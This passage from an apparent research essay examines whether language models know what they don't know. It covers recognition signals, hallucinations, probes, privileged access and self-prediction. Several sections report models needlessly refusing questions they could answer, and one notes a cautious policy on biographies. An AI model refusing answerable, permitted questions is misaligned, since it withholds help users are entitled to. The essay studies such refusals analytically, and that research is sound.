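A language model can recognise a person's name but lack a fact about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives an example in which small Polish models correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

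*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model neither recognises the name nor has the fact. A model without any facts about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with Portland.

The last possibility is that the model has stored the fact but doesn't recognise the name. Che and Li's alias test suggests this happens, since Gemma 2 2B could give some facts about an entity when it was called by a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", but not by a rarer one, such as "BFP4F".

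The table assumes a model whose refusals depend on recognition alone.

| Name | Fact | Best response | What this model does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Available | Answer | Answers | None |
| Recognised | Missing | Decline | Answers | Invented fact about a familiar subject |
| Unrecognised | Missing | Decline | Declines | None |
| Unrecognised | Stored | Answer | Declines | Needless refusal |

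A model that never declines also invents facts about names it doesn't recognise.

Needless refusals are hard to count because a refusal hides what the model would have answered. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) first let the model decline questions, then repeated the ones it declined with instructions that no longer allowed it to decline. Unless it was a lucky guess, a correct answer in the second run meant that the model had declined a question it could have answered. They also varied how readily five open models declined questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. All five gave fewer correct answers when they declined more, so some of the extra refusals were of questions they could have answered.

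Pan and colleagues score refusals with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between the probability $r_i$ that a model declines question $i$ and the probability $w_i$ that its answer would be wrong:

$$\rho_S = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\mathrm{Rank}(r_i),\, \mathrm{Rank}(w_i)\big)$$

A model with an index of 1 is more likely to decline a question the less likely it is to answer correctly. A model that relied only on recognising names would be equally likely to decline every question about the same name, so its index would be below 1 if it knew some facts about that name better than others. But the index doesn't show why a model declined, so it can't separate unrecognised names from other causes of needless refusal.

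### Fame and accuracy in the Bielik models

Brzezinka measured recognition and accuracy on the same names in four sizes of the Polish model Bielik, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, along with equally large sets of cities, writers and musicians. For each athlete, the prompt asked in Polish who the person was and requested a one-sentence answer.

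The main measure was dispersion, or how evenly activity spreads over the neurons of one MLP layer at the last token of the prompt. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the layer's activity is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and the study summarises these shares in two ways, as the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy $S$:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

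If $k$ neurons share all the activity equally, the IPR is $1/k$ and the entropy is $\log k$, so concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low entropy. Brzezinka's idea was that recalling something excites a compact set of neurons, while making something up spreads activity more widely. The measure needs no training, although the study used labels to choose the best layer and the better of IPR and entropy.

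The first three columns of figures in the table are AUROCs for dispersion. The last two give the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom all five of the model's answers were correct.

| Bielik model | Famous vs obscure | Famous vs invented | Obscure vs invented | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.699 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.741 | 2 | 16 |
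| 7B | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.824 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.806 | 19 | 33 |

Dispersion separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly in every model. Invented spellings can't explain this, since all the names in the comparison are real. Accuracy, however, depended heavily on model size. The smallest model had a nearly perfect signal of fame but did not reliably answer questions about any of the famous athletes.

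The strict count exaggerates the failures because the judge, another language model, did not allow for answers that the length limit had cut off. For the lenient count, an answer needed only the right identity and sport and no significant invented achievements. That count still rose from 6 to 33, while the signal stayed about the same.

Familiarity and reliability could be two views of one underlying quantity, although Brzezinka concludes that they can't be. Suppose each name has a single strength, which grows with model size and with how often the name occurred in training, and the model recognises a name at strength 1 but answers reliably only at strength 3. Famous athletes with strength 2 in a small model and 4 in a large one would then produce a perfect familiarity signal in both, but correct answers only in the large one. This is the single-process view of human recognition applied to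 a model. Even so, a signal that already distinguishes famous names at strength 2 can't be used to tell whether a name has reached strength 3.

The comparison between obscure and invented athletes is a control. The models know almost nothing about either group, so a pure measure of familiarity should score about 0.5, but dispersion scored between 0.699 and 0.824. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in the main comparison and chose the best layer again, 5% of the shuffles still scored above roughly 0.70. The smallest model's 0.699 could therefore be due to chance, but the two largest models scored well above that level.

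Something about the invented names must affect those models' activations. Brzezinka suggests the statistics of their word pieces or how plausible they look, and acknowledges that the models may be slightly familiar with the real names. Length could explain part of the effect, since the number of tokens alone gave 0.638 with the larger models' tokenizer. The same effect could have helped separate famous from invented names.

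Brzezinka also tested whether activations could be used to separate the famous athletes the model answered correctly about from those it got wrong. The results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds. In the largest model, a probe reached 0.929, but with only nine incorrect answers, and dispersion reached only 0.681. These tests are in line with Brzezinka's summary that dispersion detects familiarity and not reliability, but they are too small to rule out a signal of accuracy. The question "Who is this person?" also limits what the tests could find, because it is not about any particular fact.

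### Degrees of familiarity

In the follow-up study, Brzezinka sorted the real entities into ten equal groups by their Polish Wikipedia page views. In Bielik-11B, the familiarity score rose with page views across the whole range (average rank correlation of 0.57). The share of correct answers rose too, from 6% in the least viewed group to 68% in the most viewed. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the scores hardly changed with popularity (correlations of 0.09 and 0.11).

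Further training on Polish text appears to create this gradation. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its PLLuM version. One would expect a familiarity signal to grow with exposure, and psychologists also treat familiarity as a matter of degree.

How often a name appeared in a model's training text could also explain the rise in correct answers. Brzezinka found that the familiarity score still helped to predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after controlling for page views and entity type. But page views measure this exposure only roughly, so the score could improve the predictions by measuring exposure more accurately, even if it contained no information about individual facts.

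In the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the push towards "familiar" that eliminated refusals also made the model invent fluent biographies. The share of unknown names about which it gave a coherent answer rose from 27% to 100%. As with Batkin in Claude, the push did not give the model any facts about the names.

Brzezinka's pushes were much smaller, relative to the residual stream, than Ferrando and colleagues'. Brzezinka scaled them to the size of the residual stream. The push that removed every refusal works out to about 13% of the stream's norm, and the opposite push, which made the model decline questions about all the famous athletes, to about 39%. But Brzezinka added the direction at every token, including those of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma ordinarily relies on this direction at the name.

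Refusing to answer about all 42 famous athletes may have been appropriate in most cases, because Gemma-4-12B answered reliably about only seven of them in the first study. Gemma's refusals also depend on more than familiarity. It declined 52 to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies.

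### Wrong answers that draw on real knowledge

Brzezinka's results show that a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Cheang and colleagues studied what happens inside the model when this happens. They gave the base models LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and compared the answers with Wikidata.

They then measured how much each wrong answer depended on the person named. They blocked the model's attention to the name and compared the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens with and without the block. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

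$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$. The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

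In an associated hallucination, the model uses a real connection to give a wrong answer. Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago", which helps a model say in which city he studied but misleads it about where he was born. An unassociated hallucination is more like the answer "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, which the model could have written after almost any name.

Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at every stage of recall that the study examined. In LLaMA, the activations on the name had about the same norm in both cases, and the later layers received about as much information from the name. Both measures were lower for unassociated hallucinations. Near the end of the model, the last-token activations of associated hallucinations overlapped with those of correct answers, while those of unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster.

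Part of this resemblance comes from the labels, because Cheang and colleagues chose the associated cases for their strong dependence on the name. They acknowledge this, but point out that associated hallucinations and correct answers also responded similarly to changes in the activations at the name or at the last token, which the labelling didn't involve.

The model might also rely on a name without knowing any facts about the person. Asked for the father of Brenda Johnston, it could simply copy the surname. But this can't have produced many associated hallucinations, since LLaMA made hardly any about obscure people. The study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views.

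| People asked about | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| All | 29% | 11% | 60% |

For the most popular people, 48 of every 100 answers were wrong, and 14 of those 48 (29%) were associated hallucinations. For the least popular, about 1 in 95 wrong answers was an associated hallucination. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial part of the errors users see, because users tend to ask about popular subjects. The figures support this, but even for the most popular people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

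The 34% may also contain errors of both kinds. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so an answer can depend fairly strongly on the name and still count as unassociated. A lower threshold would move some of these errors into the associated group. Whatever the threshold, the model was wrong almost half the time about people whose names had almost certainly appeared often in its training data.

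Cheang and colleagues then tested whether standard detection methods could separate the wrong answers from the correct ones. The figures are AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
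| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All the methods detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly. Familiarity may explain much of the success with unassociated hallucinations. Those errors mostly concern obscure people and the correct answers mostly concern popular ones, so even page views, which require no access to the model, scored 0.87. The table doesn't show how well a probe would detect an unassociated error about a celebrity.

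### What a signal about one fact would need

A signal that detected missing facts would have to depend on the question as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues' search could not have found one, because their prompts put the name first, as in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so at the end of the title the latent has the same value whether the sentence goes on to the director, the year or the cast, even if the model knows the year but not the director.

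The end of the question, where the model has combined the name with what is being asked, is a better place to look for a signal of whether it knows the answer. Ferrando and colleagues found their uncertainty latent there, though it separated correct from wrong answers only moderately well. Cheang and colleagues' best probe for associated hallucinations also used the last token.

A proper test of such a signal would hold the name fixed. Researchers could ask a model twenty questions about each of several hundred famous people and check, for each person, whether the signal separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A signal that depended only on the name would score exactly 0.5, the chance level. Most of these studies instead pool questions about many people, so such a signal can score higher simply by separating famous people from obscure ones.

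Even a signal that responded to the question could miss some errors, because a model that recognises a name can get a fact about the entity wrong in different ways. If the model has stored nothing about Obama's birthplace, it might retrieve an answer only weakly, and a measure of retrieval strength could reveal the gap. If it strongly retrieves the wrong answer, "Chicago", that measure will look the same as for a correct answer. The model would then need further evidence, such as "Honolulu" also being active and competing with "Chicago". If it has never stored the right answer, or has stored a false one, it may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

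Asking the model several times runs into the same problem. Brzezinka sampled five answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy, which is zero if all five answers agree. It separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger Bielik models. Those figures cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, whereas the dispersion test covered only the 42 famous ones, yet Brzezinka presents the result as a success on the task where dispersion failed. In the follow-up study, which compared methods on the same real entities, semantic entropy scored 0.81 for Bielik-11B and a familiarity probe scored 0.76, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

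Cheang and colleagues also tried a consistency measure based on five answers per prompt. It scored 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones in LLaMA, presumably because a model with a strong wrong association tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

A better warning signal would not be enough for facts stored under a different name. The model would have to connect "BFP4F" to "Battlefield Play4Free" before it could tell that it had the answer, and making that connection is already part of recall.

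### Familiarity as a guide on average

A defender of the recognition signal could reply that a model doesn't need a signal for every fact, because familiarity is a good enough guide on average. This is a strong reply. If LLaMA answered 200 questions, half about people from Cheang and colleagues' least popular group and half about people from the most popular, it would get 57 right and 143 wrong. Declining every question about the obscure people would avoid 95 of those errors, about two thirds, and lose only five correct answers, so familiarity is a very useful cue.

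But the benefit depends on what people ask about. If 900 of 1,000 questions were about popular people and the rest about obscure ones, LLaMA would give 432 wrong answers about popular people and 95 about obscure ones. Declining the questions about obscure people would avoid only 18% of the errors, and almost half of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

The recognition heuristic has the same limit. *Recognition heuristic*, a short reference entry, reports that Goldstein and Gigerenzer's American participants did better on questions about German cities than about American ones, and that German participants did the reverse. Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a person recognises $n$ of $N$ cities and has to say which of two randomly chosen cities is larger. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a recognised city is larger than an unrecognised one, and $\beta$ the chance of answering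 correctly from other knowledge when one recognises both. The expected share of right answers is

$$c = \frac{2n(N-n)}{N(N-1)}\,\alpha + \frac{(N-n)(N-n-1)}{N(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}\,\beta$$

In an invented example with 100 cities, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, someone who recognises all the cities gets 60% right, and someone who recognises half gets about 68%. Recognition helps only when the person recognises one city and not the other, so a person who recognises every city can't use it. Similarly, recognition gives a model little help when users ask mostly about famous people, because it recognises most of the names.

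People seem to adjust for this to some extent. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, report that people's choices agree with the heuristic more often where recognition is a better guide. How much people depend on recognition is still disputed. Pohl, Vitouch and Marewski (2011) edited a special journal issue on the subject, but could not settle all their differences and wrote separate sections of their editorial. A model could in principle adjust too, by requiring more than familiarity before it answers a detailed question about a famous person, but it would then need a signal about the fact being asked for.

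Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, in which it had drawn on real knowledge of the person. It declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so when it had drawn on real knowledge, its refusals did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Training it to decline associated hallucinations instead did little better, with a refusal rate of 33% on new questions of that kind.

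## What an outside reader could predict equally well

Familiarity predicts many of a model's errors, but it can be measured without looking at the model. In Cheang and colleagues' study, page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as probes on the model's activations. If a public statistic can predict errors nearly as well as the recognition signal, the signal is weak evidence that the model knows something about itself.

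### Privileged access

People seem to have a special way of finding out about some of their own states. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give the example of Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. Alice can tell what she is thinking about and her classmates can't, but they can judge her height about as well as she can. Privileged access is a way of finding out about one's own states that is not equally open to an external reader with comparable resources. An external reader is any observer other than the model who predicts what the model knows.

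How hard an outside reader is to beat depends on what information it has. One reader has the question and public data, such as page views or the model's training text. Another has a different language model and a record of which questions the first model got right. A third reads the first model's activations. A model that predicts its own correct answers better than page views do may only be detecting how hard the question is, which another model could also detect. Doing better than another model of similar ability is stronger evidence of self-knowledge, because that model has read much of the same text and can also judge the question's difficulty.

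### Page views and training data

Researchers usually measure fame by page views because developers seldom publish their training data. The OLMo models are an exception, since anyone can download their complete training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) drew 5,000 entities of each of five types from Wikidata: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They counted how often each name and its unambiguous aliases occurred in OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens, then kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

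They compared these counts with Wikipedia page views and with judgments by two OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models gave each entity a popularity score from 0 to 1,000 and also judged which of two entities was more popular. To turn the pairwise judgments into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity $i$ a score $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

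The pairwise judgments agreed better with the training counts than the direct scores did. The table shows the rank correlations of page views and pairwise judgments with the training counts, averaged over the five types.

| Ranking | All entities | Rarest 200 of each type | Most frequent 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
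| OLMo 32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Page views correlate highly with training counts in the first column, but any measure that separates famous names from obscure ones would do the same, because the sample contains only very rare and very frequent names. Within either group, page views track training counts much less closely, and for the rarest names they are almost useless. Studies that use page views to control for exposure therefore do so least well among obscure names.

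Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with training exposure than with page views. Their correlations don't test this, because they compare the judgments and page views with the training counts, not with each other. The correlations do show that for the rarest names, the models' judgments match the counts better than page views do, so the models must have picked up some information about their training text that page views lack. But a reader who has the training text can count the names directly, so this isn't privileged access. The experiment also covers only the models' stated judgments of fame, not their activations or their ability to answer questions about the entities.

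*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with internal signals of familiarity in 22 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. The paper used this figure to justify page views as a measure of popularity, but it also shows how much an outside reader could learn about the models without access to them. The two rankings share about half their variance. The other half could reflect what each model in particular has learned, or just noise in either measure.

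Page views are less helpful for predicting which answer a model will choose. Abdallah and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions and varied only the popularity of the wrong options. In the hardest version, every wrong option was more popular than the right answer, and five models chose correctly only 52% of the time, even on questions they had answered correctly without options. The researchers attribute this to the pull of popular names, and report that 99.8% of the errors went to an option more popular than the right answer. But that figure had to be close to 100%, because all the wrong options were more popular.

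A better test is to compare scores on the same questions with popular and with randomly chosen wrong options. On one of the four datasets, Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with random options and 45.5% with popular ones, so popularity made almost no difference. On the same dataset, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. A reader with page views could therefore predict some of Claude's and Gemini's errors, but page views would help little in predicting Llama's.

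The relation between an entity's popularity and how much a model knows about it also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to state everything they knew about an entity and measured popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 stated 34% of the reference facts about the least popular entities and 47% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout stated about 9% in both groups. To predict how much a model knows from popularity alone, a reader would first have to know how that model's knowledge varies with popularity.

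Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 entities that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Anyone with a search engine could predict that none of the models has facts about these entities, but not which models will make claims about them anyway.

### Counting the fact instead of the name

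A reader who has the training text can do better than counting names if the text is annotated with the entities it mentions. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) provides such annotations for English Wikipedia, along with twelve models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters trained on it. A search for "Buffalo" would mix up the city, the animal and the football team, and would miss passages that refer to the team only as "the team". The annotations resolve such references using hyperlinks and two kinds of language software.

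The researchers tested the 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA, a set of questions that each link a subject to an answer, and compared five predictors of its accuracy: the subject's page views, the answer's page views, and the numbers of training passages that mention the subject, the answer, and both. The number of passages that mention both predicted accuracy best. The researchers found the same trend in models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

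The number of shared passages could predict which questions about Barack Obama a model will get right, because the number that mention Obama and Honolulu can differ from the number that mention Obama and his father. Measures that depend only on the name, such as page views or a recognition latent that fires at the end of it, give the same prediction for every question about him.

However, the reader needs to know the right answer to make this count, an advantage the model doesn't have. A reader who didn't know where Obama was born could count the passages he shares with each large American city, but Chicago might have the most. This reader would make the same mistake as a model that had learned to associate Obama with Chicago. The best predictor in LMEnt is therefore useful for explaining a model's errors, but it isn't a fair comparison for a signal that the model could use before answering.

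Counts also don't fully explain what a model knows. Larger models learned more of the facts that at least 100 passages supported, but did hardly any better on rarer ones. Among frequent facts, the model did better when the passages named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. It also forgot some facts during training, including some that more than 1,000 passages supported. So two models could have seen the same facts equally often and still know different ones. A model with privileged access to its own knowledge should be able to detect these differences.

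### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

One way to look for privileged access is to train two models to predict the behaviour of one of them. Binder and colleagues did this with simple hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of a model's continuation would be if it were given a certain opening. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on its own answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the answers of the fine-tuned Llama. Both models then predicted Llama's behaviour on tasks that weren't in their training.

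Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A lack of training examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

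Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then read off the second letter. That would explain why a model predicts itself best, since only that model can run its own computation. The idea also fits the failures. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the hypothetical response was long, such as a film review, which a model probably can't simulate in one step. The advantage also disappeared on whether Llama would give up its answer after a user asked if it was sure. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

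Predicting whether an answer will be right is harder than predicting the answer, because correctness depends on the world as well as the model. Claude might predict that it would credit Karpathy with the ImageNet paper, but that wouldn't tell it that the attribution is wrong. Simulating its own answer helps a model predict correctness only if something in the simulated answer, such as low confidence, indicates a mistake. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues tested this kind of self-prediction in 2022 on models at the level of GPT-3, with mixed but generally positive results.

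### The same test for correct answers

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations. They asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same questions and recorded which ones each model got right. Three datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics. To predict Llama's results, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on those of Gemma and Qwen, always at the last token of the question. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for purposes such as search. They call the lead of the own-model probe over the best outside probe the premium gap:

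$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \max_{\text{other}} \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

Across all the factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's own activations gave no advantage. Gemma's gave an advantage of about 0.02, but they were also the best outside predictor in most comparisons, so they may simply contain more information about the questions. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues had found something similar in 2025, when a predictor trained on the answer records of several models did about as well as probes on a single model.

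Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was obscuring a difference. On factual questions, Gemma and Llama were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe on Gemma's activations can often predict whether Llama will succeed just by detecting whether Gemma will.

To remove this help, they trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models' results differed. The own-model probes now did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. When the researchers added Qwen3 32B, a much larger model, to the outside readers, the lead remained statistically significant in seven of the nine.

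The advantage is real but very small. Ashuach and colleagues also express it as a share of the distance between the best outside score and a perfect one:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, one of the factual datasets, the gap was 0.034 and the share was 6.8%. Dividing the gap by the share gives the outside probe's score, about 0.50, so the own-model probe scored about 0.53. The same calculation for the other combinations puts the own-model probes between 0.50 and 0.57, averaged over layers. At the best layer, Gemma's gap on TriviaQA was 0.081, but its own probe scored only about 0.56. Even the probes that read a model's own activations were therefore not much better than guessing on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues expected low scores, because models tend to disagree about questions on which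 they are uncertain.

The test is also biased against the outside probes. Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations has learned to detect whether Gemma will succeed. Llama's result is the opposite of Gemma's on every question in this test, so this probe will tend to be wrong about Llama. The probe on Llama's own activations can then score higher even if it detects nothing specific to Llama. To show that Llama's activations contain information about Llama's own knowledge, its probe has to score above 0.5, and most of the own-model probes did so only narrowly.

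On mathematics, the own-model probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed, and on one of the two datasets the outside probes did better at most layers. The difficulty of a maths problem probably depends mostly on the problem itself, so probes on another model can predict it just as well, whereas whether a model recalls a fact depends more on what that model happened to learn. The own-model advantage on factual questions appeared only from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, as one would expect if it came from recall.

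Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns. The probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions, which suggests that they relied heavily on how familiar the models were with the things mentioned. But the study doesn't isolate the recognition signal, because it uses activations at the end of the question and not at the name.

### Reading the model's activations

A reader with access to a model's activations can estimate what it knows about an entity before anyone asks a question. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B predicts this fairly well at the last token of a name. To learn how much of this goes beyond public information, one would have to use the same names and labels to test page views, training counts and a probe on another model. Any of the three could do nearly as well as the latent.

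An outside reader with the weights can record every activation, run the model on any question and check its answer. So in principle the reader can obtain any information the model has about itself. If the model has privileged access, that access must lie in how the model gets the information and what it uses the information for.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model has such access, because the researchers supply part of what makes the probe work. A linear probe computes

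$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers choose the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit a large set of questions that they have already marked as right or wrong. The later layers of the model process $x$ with weights of their own. Information along $w$ makes a difference to the model's answer only if those weights respond to it, and nothing about training the probe ensures that they do.

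A probe reads a model's internal states, but it is still an outside reader, like a laboratory testing a person's blood. The test can show that the person's cholesterol is high. That information was in the person's body all along, but the person didn't know it and couldn't have acted on it. The laboratory could interpret the sample because other people had already worked out what the measurements mean.

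This also affects how to interpret the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. They call it evidence of privileged knowledge, meaning information in a model's activations that other models' activations lack. But it was a probe that used this information, and the experiment didn't test whether the model itself used it when answering or declining to answer. They acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and suggest steering as a next step.

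An outside reader with access to a model's activations may even learn more than the model reports. In both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-14B, researchers could learn more about which names the model recognised by reading its activations than by asking it.

A probe on the activations can also predict correctness from features of the question that have nothing to do with the model's memory, such as its topic or the spelling of a name. The norm of the input embedding was enough to detect most of Galeone and colleagues' invented entities. Comparing the probe with one on another model helps to rule out such cues. Copying activations between questions, as Che and Li did, tests whether the model uses the information in them.

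### Cases that would separate the readers

For most names, all the readers make the same prediction. For example, Michael Jordan has many page views, every large model knows about him, and his name activates the recognition features. To tell whether a recognition signal reflects what a particular model knows, researchers need names for which the predictions differ. The table shows each reader's prediction, and how a signal in the model would behave if it tracked familiarity and if it tracked recall.

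| Case | Page views | Another model | Familiarity signal | Recall signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person, whose biography the model learned in fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown | High | High |
| Invented person, whose name the model met often but without any facts | Unknown | Unknown | High | Low |
| Famous person, about whom the model has lost its facts | Known | Known | Probably high | Low |
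| Obscure person, covered well only in this model's training text | Unknown | Unknown | High | High |

For the first two cases, researchers could invent several hundred people and fine-tune a model on short biographies of half of them. The training text would mention the other half equally often, but in places that reveal nothing about them, such as lists of conference participants. A recognition signal that tracked recall could separate the two groups, while outside readers couldn't, because no public data or other model would contain these people. The researchers would have to fix the probe or latent before fine-tuning, since otherwise they could fit it to the new names. They would also need invented people who never appeared in the training text, to check that fine-tuning hadn't shifted the signal for all names.

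The closest precedent is a behavioural experiment by Binder and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any predictions about the new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they partly followed the change. A similar experiment with invented people would show whether a recognition signal also changes to match what the model has learned.

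Removing an entity from memory is harder. Unlearning methods try to make a trained model lose particular information, but a model that stops stating a fact might still store it. If the recognition signal stayed high after unlearning, the signal might track past exposure, or the fact might still be stored. Researchers would need to check that neither rewording the question nor further training on related text brings the fact back.

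The LMEnt models offer a way around this problem because they forget some facts without any intervention. Gottesman and colleagues saved thousands of intermediate versions of their models and identified facts that the largest model could recall at one point in training but not 20,000 steps later. The number of passages the model has seen about a fact never falls during training, so a reader who has only the counts can't predict forgetting. If a recognition signal fell when the model forgot a fact, it would be tracking the model's current knowledge. The test's weakness is that the models answer only about 7% of the PopQA questions correctly, and some of the facts they seemed to forget may have been lucky guesses.

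The last case requires two models trained on different text. Ashuach and colleagues tested a natural version of it with questions on which models disagree, but they looked at whole questions rather than names. A stricter version would train two copies of a model on the same text in a different order. Counts and page views would then be identical for both, and any difference in what they know would come from training itself. If each copy's recognition signal were higher for the names that only that copy could answer questions about, public data could not explain the result.

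Ferrando and colleagues, Che and Li, Galeone and colleagues and Brzezinka all measured recognition signals without teaching a model a new entity or removing an old one. Brzezinka came closest to testing the effect of different training data by comparing PLLuM with Llama 3.1 8B, the model it came from, and found that further training on Polish text changed the familiarity signal. The remaining test is whether the signal rose more for Polish names about which PLLuM answers correctly and Llama doesn't than for equally famous names about which PLLuM is still wrong.

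## Whether recognition amounts to knowing that one knows

Suppose the missing experiment showed that a recognition signal rose only for names the model had learned facts about. Whether the model would then know something about itself depends on what such knowledge requires. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question open for Claude. They describe circuits that "allow the model to know the extent of its own knowledge" in their introduction, but acknowledge in their discussion that Claude may only be guessing, from the entities involved, what it is likely to know about.

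For this purpose, one can count a model as knowing a fact if it reliably gives that fact when asked.

### The KK principle

Under the KK principle, whoever knows something also knows that they know it. With $K$ for "one knows that", this is

$$Kp \rightarrow KKp$$

for every proposition $p$. A weaker version requires only that the person be in a position to know that they know, for example by thinking about it.

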